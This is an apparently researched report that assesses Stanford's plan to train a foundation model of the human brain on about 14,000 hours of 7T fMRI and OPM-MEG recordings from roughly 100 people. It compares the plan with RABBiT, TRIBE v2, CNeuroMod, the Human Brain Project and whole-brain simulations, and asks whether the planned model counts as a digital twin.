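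For each brain region, RABBiT combines 100 patterns of activity shared by everyone with 15 specific to the person, and the speech determines how strongly each pattern appears. In a region with 1,000 points, the patterns for a new person consist of 15 × 1,000 = 15,000 numbers, while a separate layer that read 256 features directly would need 256,000. For a person with no recordings, RABBiT uses the average of the personal patterns from its six training participants.

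Moussa and Toneva tested RABBiT on 324 new people listening to stories. Without any recordings from them, it predicted the groups' average responses to speech more accurately than TRIBE v2 did, although by the paper's count RABBiT is about 80 times smaller. With ten minutes of scans from a person, it clearly outperformed linear models fitted to the same scans. The improvement was largest in the higher language areas, where people differ most.

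The comparison with TRIBE v2 is a little unfair, because TRIBE v2 is a general model running without its picture input, while RABBiT handles only speech. Still, it shows that a good design can make up for a much smaller size. Two of the paper's negative results are at least as interesting for Stanford. Using a larger speech network brought no significant gain, and adding 113,000 brain images from people listening to radio stories brought no consistent gain. Moussa and Toneva suggest that combining different kinds of recording may need more care. Stanford plans to combine ten campaigns in one model, though it will at least use the same scanners throughout.

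### Models that work in the other direction

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, has far more data than any of these projects but uses it for a different purpose. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that the company has collected more than 50,000 hours of neural activity from its clinical trial participants over more than two years. Most of these recordings had no detailed labels and went unused for a long time. Neuralink has now trained AI on them, and its software can calibrate itself to a user several times faster, according to *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. According to *Рекорд мозга* (Antipov, 2026), the company also says that one participant controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second and that its software now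 stays accurate for longer.

Neuralink's system is a decoder, which infers what a person wants to do from their brain activity. An encoding model like Stanford's does the reverse and predicts the brain activity. Success at decoding doesn't guarantee success at encoding, because a decoder can ignore any activity that isn't relevant to its task. To move a cursor, for example, it needs only the intended direction and speed.

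*A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) suggests that pooling recordings also works for decoders. Training its model on 2,000 hours of neuron recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people improved performance on eight decoding tasks. Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2 reconstructs sentences from recordings made outside the head. Meta reports that it gets 61% of words right on average and 78% for the best participant, compared with 8% for other methods that don't require surgery. Recordings from outside the skull evidently contain more usable information than earlier decoders extracted, which is encouraging for Stanford.

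### What carries over to Stanford's plan

The strongest support for Stanford's plan is that a shared network can learn from several brains and then adapt quickly to another. Wang and colleagues showed this with mice, and TRIBE v2 and RABBiT show it with people. The result held for measurements of single neurons and of blood flow, and across very different network designs, so it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one network. If it also holds for Stanford's recordings, researchers elsewhere could adapt the finished model to their own participants with perhaps an hour of scanning each.

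The accuracy of the mouse model is much less likely to carry over to humans. Each mouse recording followed thousands of neurons separately, while each voxel in a human scan gives only a slow, blended signal. That may be why Wang and colleagues could train their core from scratch on about 15 hours of recordings, while TRIBE, TRIBE v2 and RABBiT all started from networks already trained on enormous amounts of text, sound or video. Researchers also can't use electron microscopy to check what a model has inferred about the wiring of a healthy person's brain, because that would require slicing up the brain.

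TRIBE predicted brain activity less accurately for unfamiliar films, and Stanford's model might fail in the same way. A new season of a sitcom TRIBE had trained on was an easy test, but the correlation between predicted and measured activity fell by almost half on a silent film. Some of Stanford's held-out conditions should therefore be very unlike the training data.

Modelling the tasks is a bigger step. TRIBE v2 receives a film's pictures, sound and words but no information about what the viewer is trying to do. If the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's team showed a street scene twice, asking participants first to follow a conversation and then to count the cyclists, TRIBE v2 would predict the same brain activity both times. Stanford's model will need the instructions as an input and must learn from the recordings how they change the response. It must also predict what participants say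 and remember. Meta's paper calls the lack of behaviour a fundamental limitation of TRIBE v2, which treats the brain as a passive observer.

The existing human models also provide little evidence about whether the finer detail of Stanford's scans will be predictable. TRIBE v2 predicts activity at points about 3 millimetres apart on the cortex, and Meta's team sampled the scans within a ball 6 millimetres wide around each point, so even its 7-tesla test measured fairly coarse patterns. RABBiT uses four times as many points for the same area, but Moussa and Toneva trained it on 3-tesla scans. None of these models predicts MEG recordings. The closest precedent for that is Jin and Wehbe's small network.

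Predictions are weakest deep in the brain, where TRIBE v2's scores were two to three times lower than in the cortex, though still above chance in most areas. This could be a problem as early as the first campaign, which includes memory judgments, because the hippocampus is one of these deep areas and MEG will add little information about it.

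## Are 14,000 hours from 100 people enough?

The planned dataset would be about twelve times as large as the biggest existing one that follows a few people intensively. That is probably enough to train a model that predicts how people like the participants respond to new films and everyday tasks. But a hundred people are too few to show how brains differ across the population. The team will also find it hard to collect so many hours in five years.

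### What the schedule requires

The plan averages about 140 hours of recording per person and 54 hours a week in total. Stanford has not stated how it will divide the hours between the 7T fMRI and OPM-MEG scanners. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute describes the recordings only as sequential on its project page. An even split would give each participant about 70 hours in each scanner, and each scanner would record for about 27 hours a week.

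If every visit produces two hours of data, each participant has to come in 70 times. But two hours is a lot to expect from one visit. *Cephalonauts One* (2026), a dataset of three French speakers listening to podcasts, has about 75 minutes of fMRI from each visit, in runs of roughly 15 minutes. At that rate, each participant's 140 hours would take 112 visits. If each visit occupied a scanner for two hours, including preparation and breaks, each of Stanford's two scanners would be busy 43 hours a week for five years.

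Other researchers will want to use the scanners too. The OPM-MEG system's funders include a shared-instrument programme, the psychology and neurology departments, the Graduate School of Education and a centre for music research (Stanford University, 2026). The team could record in the evenings and at weekends, but it would need more trained operators. If ethics approval and recruitment delayed the first recordings until May 2027, the team would have to average 60 hours a week instead of 54.

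A rough estimate of the scanning cost is $11.5 million, for 7,000 hours each of 7T fMRI and MEG. This assumes hourly costs of $1,093 for fMRI and $550 for MEG, which *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2025) estimated from publicly available prices. Stanford has its own scanners and may pay less, but it will also have to pay participants and train the model. The *Cephalonauts One* volunteers received €80 per visit. At that rate, 112 visits by each of 100 people would cost about €900,000.

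### What earlier projects managed

The closest precedent is the Courtois Project on Neural Modelling (CNeuroMod) in Montreal, which supplied the recordings for the Algonauts contest. Its 2022 documentation described a plan to scan six people weekly for five years and collect 500 hours of data from each. Boyle (2025) reported that the project had completed its five years with 200 hours of fMRI per person.

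The two figures may not be quite comparable, because the plan also included MEG. But the MEG recording seems to have gone slowly, since PennLINC's *Neural Modelling*, a description of the dataset, lists fMRI, body sensors and a smaller amount of EEG, but no MEG. The Covid-19 pandemic also fell in the middle of the project. Even so, an experienced team with six committed participants averaged fewer than five hours of fMRI a week, and Stanford needs nearly twelve times as many hours of recording.

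The Natural Scenes Dataset is the best-known intensive collection made with a 7-tesla scanner. Its eight participants looked at thousands of photographs over 30 to 40 sessions each, according to *iMIND* (2025), and judged whether they had seen each picture before. This tested their memory and kept them engaged. Only four completed all 40 sessions, as Banville and colleagues note. CNeuroMod had similar gaps. In *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* (2025), four of the six participants took part in an image-recognition task, and three completed all 36 sessions.

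Stanford's schedule of 112 visits over five years, or about one every 16 days, is less demanding than CNeuroMod's weekly scans. But it is harder to find a hundred unusually dedicated people than six. If a tenth of the participants left at the end of each year and nobody replaced them, about 66 would remain in the fifth year, and the project would collect roughly 11,500 hours. New recruits could make up the missing hours, but they would have missed the earlier campaigns, so fewer people would have recordings from all ten.

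Fatigue is harder to measure. A tired participant moves more and pays less attention, so the model learns from noisier data. Stanford's tasks should help, because participants who expect to describe a scene have a reason to watch it.

| Collection | People | Hours per person | Scanner | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Scenes Dataset | 8 | About 30–40 | 7T fMRI | Recognising photographs |
| CNeuroMod | 6 | Up to 200 | 3T fMRI | Films, video games, tests of vision, memory, language and emotion |
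| Human Connectome Project, 7T films | 176 | About 1 | 7T fMRI | Watching film clips |
| *Cephalonauts One* | 3 | About 30 | fMRI | Listening to podcasts |
| Data pooled for TRIBE v2 | 720 | 1.6 on average | Mostly 3T fMRI | Watching films, listening to stories |
| Stanford's plan | About 100 | About 140 | 7T fMRI and OPM-MEG | Ten campaigns, starting with scene descriptions |

Participants in the Human Connectome Project spent only part of their time in the 7-tesla scanner watching the hour of film. According to *BrainWorld* (2026), they watched the clips in the first and fourth sessions, after scans in which they rested.

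Stanford's participants would each spend less time being scanned than CNeuroMod's, and perhaps only a third as long in an MRI scanner. The project would be new in recording so many people for so long with the same two instruments and the same tasks. Researchers have pooled old studies to get data from more people, but the scanners and tasks vary between those studies. For example, *Open-fMIND* (2026), a collection of public fMRI data for training brain models, includes recordings of people watching dance, watching *Game of Thrones* and reading Braille.

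### The other Digital Brain Project

A separate programme with almost the same name is also collecting brain recordings to train a foundation model. The Rothschild Hospital Foundation in Paris coordinates it, Meta funds it, and the Université de Montréal is a partner. The Rothschild Hospital Foundation's press release *The Digital Brain Project* (July 2026) gives a total budget of $15 million and describes the goal as a digital twin of the human brain, which makes the two projects even easier to confuse.

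The foundation received 58 applications and chose nine teams, from Switzerland, France, Canada and the United States. Each will get up to $500,000, for a total of at most $4.5 million. A tenth laboratory, in Paris, is also taking part. The foundation plans to spend a further $10 million on expanding the programme.

Participants will play interactive games and solve problems inside MEG or high-field MRI scanners. The foundation chose games because players have to look, read, move and make decisions at the same time. This could fill a gap left by models of passive viewing such as TRIBE v2. But players make different choices and therefore see different things, so researchers have fewer identical moments to compare when they estimate the noise ceiling. The teams will also give participants controlled tests of thinking and reasoning, which should help. The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Grant from Meta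 for the Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes at least one narrower study, in which Columbia University, Western University and the University of Glasgow will use 7T fMRI to study vision.

The foundation says it wants to build the largest repository of brain activity recorded with naturalistic stimuli, but its press release includes no target in hours. At Banville and colleagues' prices, $500,000 would pay for about 460 hours of 7T fMRI or 910 hours of MEG, with nothing left for staff. The first nine grants will therefore almost certainly produce less data than Stanford plans to collect. But data from nine teams should be a better test of whether a model works outside the laboratory that built it, if the teams can standardise their recordings.

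Russell Poldrack, a leader of Stanford's project, sits on the six-member scientific committee that chose the Paris project's teams and supports its work. Both projects have promised to share their data. If they also agreed on a few common tasks, each could test its model on the other's recordings.

### More people or more hours each?

Stanford could use the same 14,000 hours to record 20 people for 700 hours each or 1,000 people for 14 hours each. Studies of this trade-off seem to contradict each other, mainly because they test different things.

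Banville and colleagues trained networks to use a recording of a person's brain to identify the picture that person was looking at. They used 498 hours of data from 84 people and tested the networks on new recordings from the same people. More hours per person steadily improved the results, but adding more people helped little and sometimes made the results worse. In the largest group, doubling the number of people from 24 to 48 raised the correlation by 0.004, which was not statistically significant.

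*Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) tested networks on people who were not in the training data and concluded that the variety of people was the main limit. For identifying sleep stages, two to three hours from each of about 35 people were enough for more than 85% of the achievable improvement. Recording the same people for longer then added little. However, when the total amount of data stayed the same, how it was divided between people and hours usually made little difference. Sorting sleep into a few stages is also far easier than predicting the activity of thousands of voxels.

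The number of people and the amount of scanning can't fully replace each other. *Comparing and Scaling fMRI Features for Brain-Behavior Prediction* (2025) describes models that estimated people's age, sex and cognitive ability from their scans. Both more people and more scanning improved the estimates. But for sex and cognitive ability, adding people eventually stopped helping when each person's scans were short.

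Stanford's compromise makes sense for a model that has to learn ten kinds of mental function. With 1,000 people, each campaign would get an average of 1.4 hours per person, split between two scanners, which is too little to learn much about any individual's responses. With 20 people, the model could learn each brain very well, but the team would have few people left to test whether it works on someone new.

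### What 100 volunteers can represent

A hundred participants are plenty to model what people's brains have in common. The Dosenbach Lab at Washington University scanned only ten people, aged 24 to 34, for many hours each and found common variants in the layout of the brain's large networks. If one person in ten has a particular variant, Stanford can expect to record about ten examples.

A sample of 100 people is less useful for studying rarer differences. If a trait occurs in 1% of people, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes nobody with it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the sample does include someone with the trait, there will often be only one such person, and the researchers couldn't tell which of that person's peculiarities are related to the trait.

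A hundred people are also too few to measure weak links between brain activity and traits such as anxiety or intelligence. If the true correlation is 0.1, the correlation measured in a study of 100 people would usually fall between −0.1 and 0.3, so some studies would find a link in the wrong direction. Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* that researchers can need thousands of participants to find such links that later studies can reproduce. Recording each person for longer makes the individual measurements more reliable but doesn't enlarge the sample.

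The sample won't be random either. Volunteers will have to live near Stanford for years, make time for dozens of visits and lie still in a narrow tube. People with certain metal implants can't enter a 7-tesla scanner. These requirements will tend to exclude people who are frail, seriously ill or short of free time. The CNeuroMod participants who did the image task were all healthy, right-handed and between 39 and 49 when the project began. Stanford's project page gives no age range or health criteria for its volunteers.

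This limits the project's medical aims most. The institute hopes the model will eventually help researchers "identify meaningful differences between patients". Healthy volunteers can provide a baseline, but the team would need recordings of patients to learn what the differences are.

### How accuracy grows with more data

Several groups have measured scaling curves for brain data, though few for exactly the kind of model that Stanford plans.

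| Study | What the model predicted | What the researchers increased | Range | Result | Levelling off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonello and colleagues | fMRI responses to stories | Stories per person | Up to about 95 (20 hours) | +122% per tenfold increase | No |
| Antonello and colleagues | fMRI responses to stories | Size of the language model | 125 million to 175 billion parameters | +4.4% per tenfold increase | Yes, above 30 billion |
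| TRIBE v2 | fMRI responses to films | Hours per person | Dozens of hours | Steady gain on a logarithmic scale | No |
| Banville and colleagues | Pictures, from brain recordings | Hours of recording | Up to 160 (7T fMRI) and 46 (MEG) | Slope of 0.075 for 7T fMRI and 0.064 for MEG | No |
| Lane and colleagues | Hidden parts of fMRI scans | Hours and people together | 110 to 1,800 hours, 50 to 880 people | Error fell along a power law | No |

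Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) give the most informative curve of accuracy against data for Stanford in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*. They fitted encoding models to fMRI recordings from three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of stories. Accuracy grew with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about the same amount.

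Suppose a model scores 0.10 after 2 hours of training data and 0.22 after 20 hours, which is close to the reported slope. If the curve continued, the model would score about 0.29 after 70 hours and 0.32 after 140. The second 70 hours would raise the score by only 0.036, the same gain as going from one hour to two. More data would still help, but each further gain of that size would require far more scanner time.

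The curve also has to flatten eventually, because no model can consistently exceed the noise ceiling. Antonello and colleagues found that their best models were close to the ceiling in the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain, and in the higher auditory cortex. More hours of stories would do little to improve predictions there, though areas with poorer predictions still had room to improve.

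The levelling off with larger language models probably had a different cause. Antonello and colleagues suggest that a shortage of brain data held the largest models back. For each voxel, they had about 33,000 readings and had to fit a weight for every feature at four time delays. The 30-billion-parameter model has 7,168 features, so it needs 28,672 weights. The next size up has 9,216 features and needs 36,864 weights, more than the number of readings. With 70 hours of fMRI per person, Stanford could fit models of that size more reliably.

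Meta's curve for TRIBE v2 extends to more hours. Its data came from four people who were scanned for an average of 67 hours each, close to the 70 hours of fMRI per person that Stanford would collect if it divided the hours evenly. This is direct evidence that recording one person for that long is worthwhile, at least when they watch films in a 3-tesla scanner.

The evidence for MEG is thinner. Banville and colleagues plotted correlation against the logarithm of recording hours and found the steepest slopes for 7T fMRI and MEG, the two methods Stanford will use. The slopes for 3T fMRI and EEG were 0.048 and 0.045. But the MEG and 7T curves came from separate groups of only four people each, so the difference between their slopes is within the margin of error. Their networks were also decoders, whereas Stanford plans to build an encoding model. *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain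 recordings across 723 participants* (2024) found that identifying words from MEG and EEG improved roughly logarithmically with more data, and that results were better in datasets with longer recordings of each person.

There is also some evidence that more fMRI data can improve predictions of faster signals. In *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026), researchers adjusted a language model with fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, then used it to predict signals from electrodes on the brain's surface. The predictions improved with the logarithm of the number of stories, mostly at electrodes whose signals the model already predicted well. This is encouraging for Stanford's plan to combine a slow signal with a fast one.

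### Why text models may be a poor guide

The hope that more data will keep improving the model comes partly from language models, whose errors have fallen predictably as companies trained them on more text. Researchers often describe this with a power law:

*L* = *c* + *A* *x*^(−*α*)

*L* is the model's error, *x* is the amount of data, *α* sets how quickly the error falls, and *c* is the error that would remain even with unlimited data.

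Estimating *c* requires data over a very wide range, which brain recordings rarely provide. Mauricio and colleagues fitted a version of this formula to 20 combinations of network and EEG dataset. In 11 of them, *c* came out as zero, which implies that unlimited data would allow perfect decoding. Noise in the recordings makes that impossible, so although the fits describe the measured range well, they can't show where the improvement will end.

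Stanford also can't increase its data the way language-model companies did. Yamins told Weiler that language models learn from perhaps 10,000 times as much text as a person sees in a lifetime, and that collecting brain data on the scale of the internet would be hard. Going from CNeuroMod's 1,200 hours to 14,000 is roughly a tenfold increase, and on a logarithmic curve each tenfold increase brings the same gain.

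Adding hours of brain data also tends to make the data less uniform. Ye and colleagues point out that when researchers enlarge an fMRI collection, they usually add new scanners, sites and procedures along with new people. Stanford avoids most of this problem by using the same two scanners throughout, but each new campaign will change the task, and hours of data from one task may do little to improve predictions about another. More data also don't always improve models in biology as they generally do with text. Mauricio and colleagues cite a study in which foundation models of single cells tended to stop improving as their training data grew.

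A bigger network won't necessarily make up for limited data. Ye and colleagues trained networks with 2 million to 92 million parameters on between 2,585 and 63,401 fMRI recordings, then used them to estimate things like age, sex and diagnosis. Larger networks gained more from extra data than smaller ones did. For the same amount of computing, adding data improved results on more tasks than enlarging the network did.

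Stanford could find out fairly early whether it has chosen the right mix of people and hours. If the team divides the time equally, the first campaign will give it 14 hours from each of 100 people. The team could set aside 20 people for testing, then train one model on 7 hours from each of the other 80 and another on all 14 hours from only 40 of those 80. Both models would train on 560 hours. If the 80-person model predicted the 20 test participants better, the team would have good reason to recruit new volunteers for the later campaigns instead of bringing back the same 100.

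## Is the planned model a digital twin?

The planned model is not a digital twin in the strict sense, because the Stanford team plans to model what people's brains have in common, not one particular brain. It would be closer to a digital twin if doctors fitted it to a patient and kept correcting it with new scans. It also differs from a full copy of someone's brain and from a simulation built up from individual neurons, which the European Union's Human Brain Project tried to make.

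### What counts as a digital twin

The term emerged at NASA around 2010, for a simulation that would "mirror the life of its flying twin". The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) broadened an aerospace definition to cover natural and social systems too. Under this definition, a digital twin:

- imitates the structure, context and behaviour of a real system
- changes as new data arrive from that system
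- makes predictions
- informs worthwhile decisions.

In a digital twin, information must flow both ways between the real system and the model. This lets people tailor the twin to one particular counterpart and distinguishes it from an ordinary simulation.

Suppose two aircraft of the same type leave the factory together, and one then makes only short flights from a coastal runway. A model of the aircraft type would predict the same wear for both. Engineers with a digital twin of the coastal aircraft would feed in its inspection results, use the predictions to decide when to ground it for repairs, and update the twin again afterward.

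The definition is less demanding in other ways. The National Academies accept machine-learning models, so a neural network can qualify. The loop can also be slow and include people. In one of their examples, doctors update a cancer patient's twin after a scan and then use it to plan treatment.

| Condition | Does Stanford's plan meet it? |
|---|---|
| One particular counterpart | No. The team will train one model on about 100 people. |
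| Structure, context and behaviour | Partly. The model should reflect tasks and behaviour, but its units don't represent particular brain cells. |
| Updates from the counterpart | Partly. New recordings will refine the model, but they come from a group. |
| Predictions | Yes, if the model works. |
| Decisions | Partly. Results will guide the next experiments, while treatment is a long-term goal. |

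Using the model to guide experiments partly meets the National Academies' definition of a digital twin, which includes changes to how people observe a system as well as changes to the system itself. But the project has no plan to keep a personal model of each participant up to date, for example if someone has a concussion during the project.

The National Academies also want each prediction to come with a level of confidence. A basic encoding model gives only one number for each voxel. Yamins's newer method, PSI, predicts a range of outcomes with their probabilities, so the team may be able to add confidence levels.

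### Who calls it a twin?

Yamins told Weiler in 2025 that the aim was to capture the brain's processes, not any individual's memories. He said that modelling an individual would be "quite beyond our capacities at this point" and that the digital brain "won't have a personality". He was speaking before the launch, but his description fits the current plan to train a single model across many participants.

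The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute describes the project on its web page as "building a predictive model of the human brain" and also calls the model a "digital observatory". In the headline of its launch announcement, the institute says the project will "measure and model the human brain". The Transmitter, however, reported the launch as a plan for a digital twin.

People at Stanford have used the term "digital twin" too. Weiler, who hosts the institute's podcast, introduced Yamins's idea there as "a foundation model, a digital twin of the human brain". Tolias, whose group made the mouse model, told Stanford Medicine (2025) that it would eventually be possible to build digital twins of "at least parts of the human brain".

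These researchers and writers use the term loosely, for a model that responds to stimuli much as a brain does. Meta calls TRIBE v2 "a digital twin of human neural activity", although it was trained on data from many people. The twin that Stanford University (2025) described does have a single counterpart, "one particular mouse", but the university presented the twin's ability to outlive the mouse as an advantage. Under the strict definition this is a problem, because nobody can update the model with new data from the mouse after it dies.

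Several experts told the National Academies' committee that "digital twin" has no agreed definition, so neither use is simply wrong. But the loose use can mislead people who hear "twin" and expect a copy of a particular person.

### Fitting the model to one patient

Doctors could turn a general model into something closer to a twin by treating it as a first guess about a patient, then correcting the guess with the patient's own scans. A standard way to do this is

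new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (measurement − old estimate)

*K* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far to trust the new measurement:

*K* = variance of old estimate ÷ (variance of old estimate + variance of measurement)

Suppose people's responses to faces in some brain region average 2, with a variance of 1. A patient's first scan gives 3, with an error variance of 3. *K* is then 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25, and the estimate for this patient rises from 2 to 2.25. If ten scans average 3, the estimate reaches 2.77. The estimate depends mostly on the general model at first, and more on the patient's own data as scans accumulate.

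This works only if the patient's brain stays the same. If a drug or an illness may have changed it since the last scan, the variance of the old estimate has to go up before the next correction so that the new scan counts for more. To close the loop, doctors would use the model's prediction to choose a treatment, scan the patient again and correct the model.

Researchers who develop brain implants have a similar idea. UCSF Magazine's *Building a Silicon Brain* describes training a network on many people's brain activity so that an implant could restore a new patient's speech or movement without lengthy calibration.

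Another group has built individual models directly. In November 2026, Zhang Mengran reported in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily that an international team had made "digital twin brains" of 6,986 people aged 18 to 100 in 16 countries. Each consists of equations for 90 connected brain regions. The team adjusted the equations until the simulated fMRI signal resembled the signal recorded from the person at rest. This gave estimates of how active and variable the regions were and of the balance between excitation and inhibition. These estimates differed between healthy people and people with dementia.

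Each of these models has a real counterpart, which Stanford's general model lacks. But the team has not yet tested whether the models can predict how a person will change over time or after treatment. The models are also far coarser than Stanford's planned model. Because the team fitted them to people at rest, the fit is no evidence that they could predict a response to a film or a story.

### The Human Brain Project

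Researchers can also start from cells instead of scans. They write equations for each type of neuron, connect the simulated neurons and observe the resulting activity. Stanford's network will contain no simulated cells, and training will adjust it only to match recordings and behaviour.

The Human Brain Project was the most ambitious attempt at a simulation of this kind. Its leaders made the case for it in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, shortly before the EU chose the project in 2013 for a ten-year programme worth up to €1 billion. They thought the first human brain simulations might be possible before 2020. Their long-term goal was a single model accurate from the whole brain down to its molecules. Researchers would book time on it, as astronomers do on telescopes, and use it to develop tests for autism and schizophrenia and treatments for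 depression and Alzheimer's disease.

Their evidence came from an earlier project, Blue Brain, which had simulated a column of rat cortex about half a millimetre wide, with a few tens of thousands of cells. In 2008 the researchers gave the column a simulated electrical pulse. Activity spread between its layers and oscillated, as it does in slices of living brain, although nobody had programmed it to. This was an achievement, but a slice of brain in a dish doesn't see or remember, so the test gave little evidence about whether a larger simulation would.

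Critics objected that nobody could measure the connections at the brain's 100 trillion synapses. The project's leaders agreed but said they would work out the rules by which brains grow their connections and have a computer apply them. Such rules might produce a typical brain, but they could not reproduce a particular person's brain, because experience also shapes its connections.

*The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026), a review of a decade of large neuroscience projects, describes a different objection from the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini. He doubted that simulating a vast circuit in detail, when most of the details are unknown, would show what the circuit computes. Even perfect data would not solve this problem, because a simulation can be as hard to understand as the brain itself.

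The project's management also drew open letters and critical editorials. Its leader, Henry Markram, had told a TED audience in 2009 that if Blue Brain succeeded, a hologram of an emulated brain would speak to them in ten years. The project removed Markram from its leadership in 2015 and shifted part of its effort to the more modest goal of building software and data infrastructure for other neuroscientists.

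Some of that infrastructure is still useful. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) mentions SpiNNaker, a computer designed to run simulated neurons; NEST, a program for simulating networks of neurons; and The Virtual Brain, a collection of modelling tools that researchers were testing in a large clinical trial. The scientific results of the big simulations were more modest. Reviewers for the journal eLife called the results of a recent paper solid, but thought the researchers could probably have got them from a much smaller part of the model.

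### A simulation with 86 billion neurons

Lu and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, have since simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. They based it on brain scans of their co-author Jianfeng Feng, so unlike Stanford's model, it corresponds to a particular person.

Each simulated neuron is very simple. Incoming signals raise its voltage, which leaks away over time. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending out a pulse, and resets. For example, suppose a neuron starts at zero, keeps 90% of its voltage from one millisecond to the next, gains 1 unit per millisecond from its inputs and has a threshold of 5. It will fire after 7 milliseconds. If it gains only 0.4 units per millisecond, the leak keeps its voltage below 4, so it never fires.

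The team used Feng's scans to decide how many neurons to put in each voxel and how likely neurons in different voxels were to connect. The full network had 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 to 119 seconds, depending on how often the neurons fired.

At rest, the simulated fMRI signal had an average correlation of 0.93 with Feng's real one. The team had repeatedly adjusted the model to follow that same recording, so the result shows that the model can fit a scan closely, but not that it can predict a new one.

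In a second, harder test, Feng looked at pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant they were. The team estimated the input to Feng's primary visual cortex from its recorded activity, fed this input into the simulation and let the activity spread, with the rest of the brain still on its resting settings. The simulated activity had an average correlation of about 0.52 with the real scan. The correlation was 0.98 in the visual area, which the team had fitted, but only 0.37 in the structures beneath the cortex and 0.35 in the brainstem. Ratings that the team predicted from the simulated activity correlated at 0.575 with Feng's real ratings, accounting for about a third of the variance.

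So the simulation captured something about how activity spreads through Feng's brain. But the team worked out its input from a scan of Feng looking at the pictures, rather than giving it the pictures themselves. Stanford's model is supposed to start from the picture and predict the scan.

The number of neurons is also a poor measure of how detailed the match is. Lu and colleagues fitted a version with 200 million neurons, then drew the settings for the 86-billion-neuron version at random from the distributions they had estimated. They report that larger networks built this way produce much the same fMRI signal. The full network has an average of 3.6 million neurons per voxel, and the scan can't show what any one of them does.

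Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out a good deal, including the changes in connections that allow a brain to learn. They also say that interaction between the model and the living brain is an important problem they must still solve before they have a digital twin.

### Copying a whole brain

Whole-brain emulation would mean copying a particular brain's wiring and function closely enough that the copy behaves as the original does. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses "digital twin" in roughly this sense, for a recreation of a single brain that can learn, adapt and respond like the original. Such an emulation would presumably have the person's memories and personality, but Yamins said the digital brain would not.

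Researchers would need to know which neurons connect, how strong each connection is and how the connections change with experience. A human brain is roughly a million times larger than the cubic millimetre of mouse brain that the MICrONS project mapped. Even a complete wiring map wouldn't by itself show how strong each connection is or how it changes.

More hours of scanning would not turn Stanford's model into an emulation. Suppose one person has learned French and another Italian, and the difference between their brains lies in which neighbouring neurons connect. When both hear a sentence in a language that neither knows, the same number of neurons could be active in each voxel, so their scans could look the same. Testing them in French would reveal the difference, but no practical set of tests could cover everything a person knows. The model could still predict very well how people in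 general respond to speech.

### Lessons from a decade of large brain projects

Mineault, who writes a newsletter about neuroscience and AI, based the August 2026 review on *The Future of the Brain*, a 2014 book of essays. The planners of several large projects had contributed to the book, so Mineault could compare their promises with what happened.

The Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle came out best. Its contributors had described plans to catalogue the brain's cell types, their connections and their responses to stimuli, and the institute has since put the promised datasets online for free. Mineault concludes that a detailed roadmap can generally succeed if it has a budget and an organisation behind it. Comparing a few projects with hindsight gives only weak evidence for a general rule, but the explanation is plausible, because a team that has promised a catalogue can easily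 tell how much of it is missing.

Stanford's plan for collecting data specifies the scanners, the approximate number of people and hours, and a five-year period. The goal for the model is much vaguer. The institute proposes "the most detailed and accurate foundation models of the human brain ever attempted", which the team could achieve with only a small improvement on today's models. The project would be easier to judge if the team published target scores for new people and unfamiliar tasks before training begins.

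Mineault blames some of the Human Brain Project's trouble on its size. With more than 100 institutions, it needed a single leader with a clear and achievable vision, and Markram had promised too much. Stanford should have far less of this trouble, since one institute runs the project and most of its people work on the same campus. However, the budget is undisclosed, so it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the spending matches the goals.

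The most encouraging difference is that Stanford will collect its own data. In Mineault's view, the Human Brain Project went wrong by being purely computational, since it needed cellular details that nobody had the tools to measure and never intended to measure them. The Stanford team will measure the same signals its model has to predict, so it can find out quite quickly when the model is wrong. It can't check the super-resolution hypothesis this way, because the hypothesis concerns detail that neither scanner can record.

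Even if that hypothesis fails, the project could still be worthwhile. Mineault found that projects to build new tools often succeeded by showing that a capability was worth having, even when researchers later achieved it by a different method. Recordings of the same people in both scanners would be useful to anyone with a better idea for combining the two kinds of data.

Mineault also notes that turning neuroscience into treatments is still hard, and that experts are very bad at predicting technologies that improve exponentially. Stanford's clinical goals therefore deserve more caution than its research plans. The team probably shouldn't commit to one network design now, because AI is likely to change a great deal before the last recordings come in. Researchers can train better networks on the old recordings later, though the quality of those recordings will be fixed.

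## Would a model that predicts the brain also explain it?

Predicting the brain would not be enough to explain it, because a network can predict data almost perfectly without containing anything like the process that produced the data. But researchers can look inside a network, change it and run it again, which they can't do with a person, so an accurate model could still help them find an explanation.

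### The debate between Brunton and Mineault

According to The Transmitter, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in The Journal of Neuroscience on 11 November 2026 whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether explaining it requires modelling the body. Brunton is a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, and Mineault reviewed the record of large brain projects. They planned to continue the debate four days later at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting.

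The programme for that meeting, the Society for Neuroscience's *Featured Panel Sessions*, gives their positions. Brunton's premise is that brains evolved to control bodies, so studying neural computation without a body limits what researchers can learn. Mineault's premise is that foundation models are building up an "ecosystem" of data in which accurate prediction lets researchers discover mechanisms.

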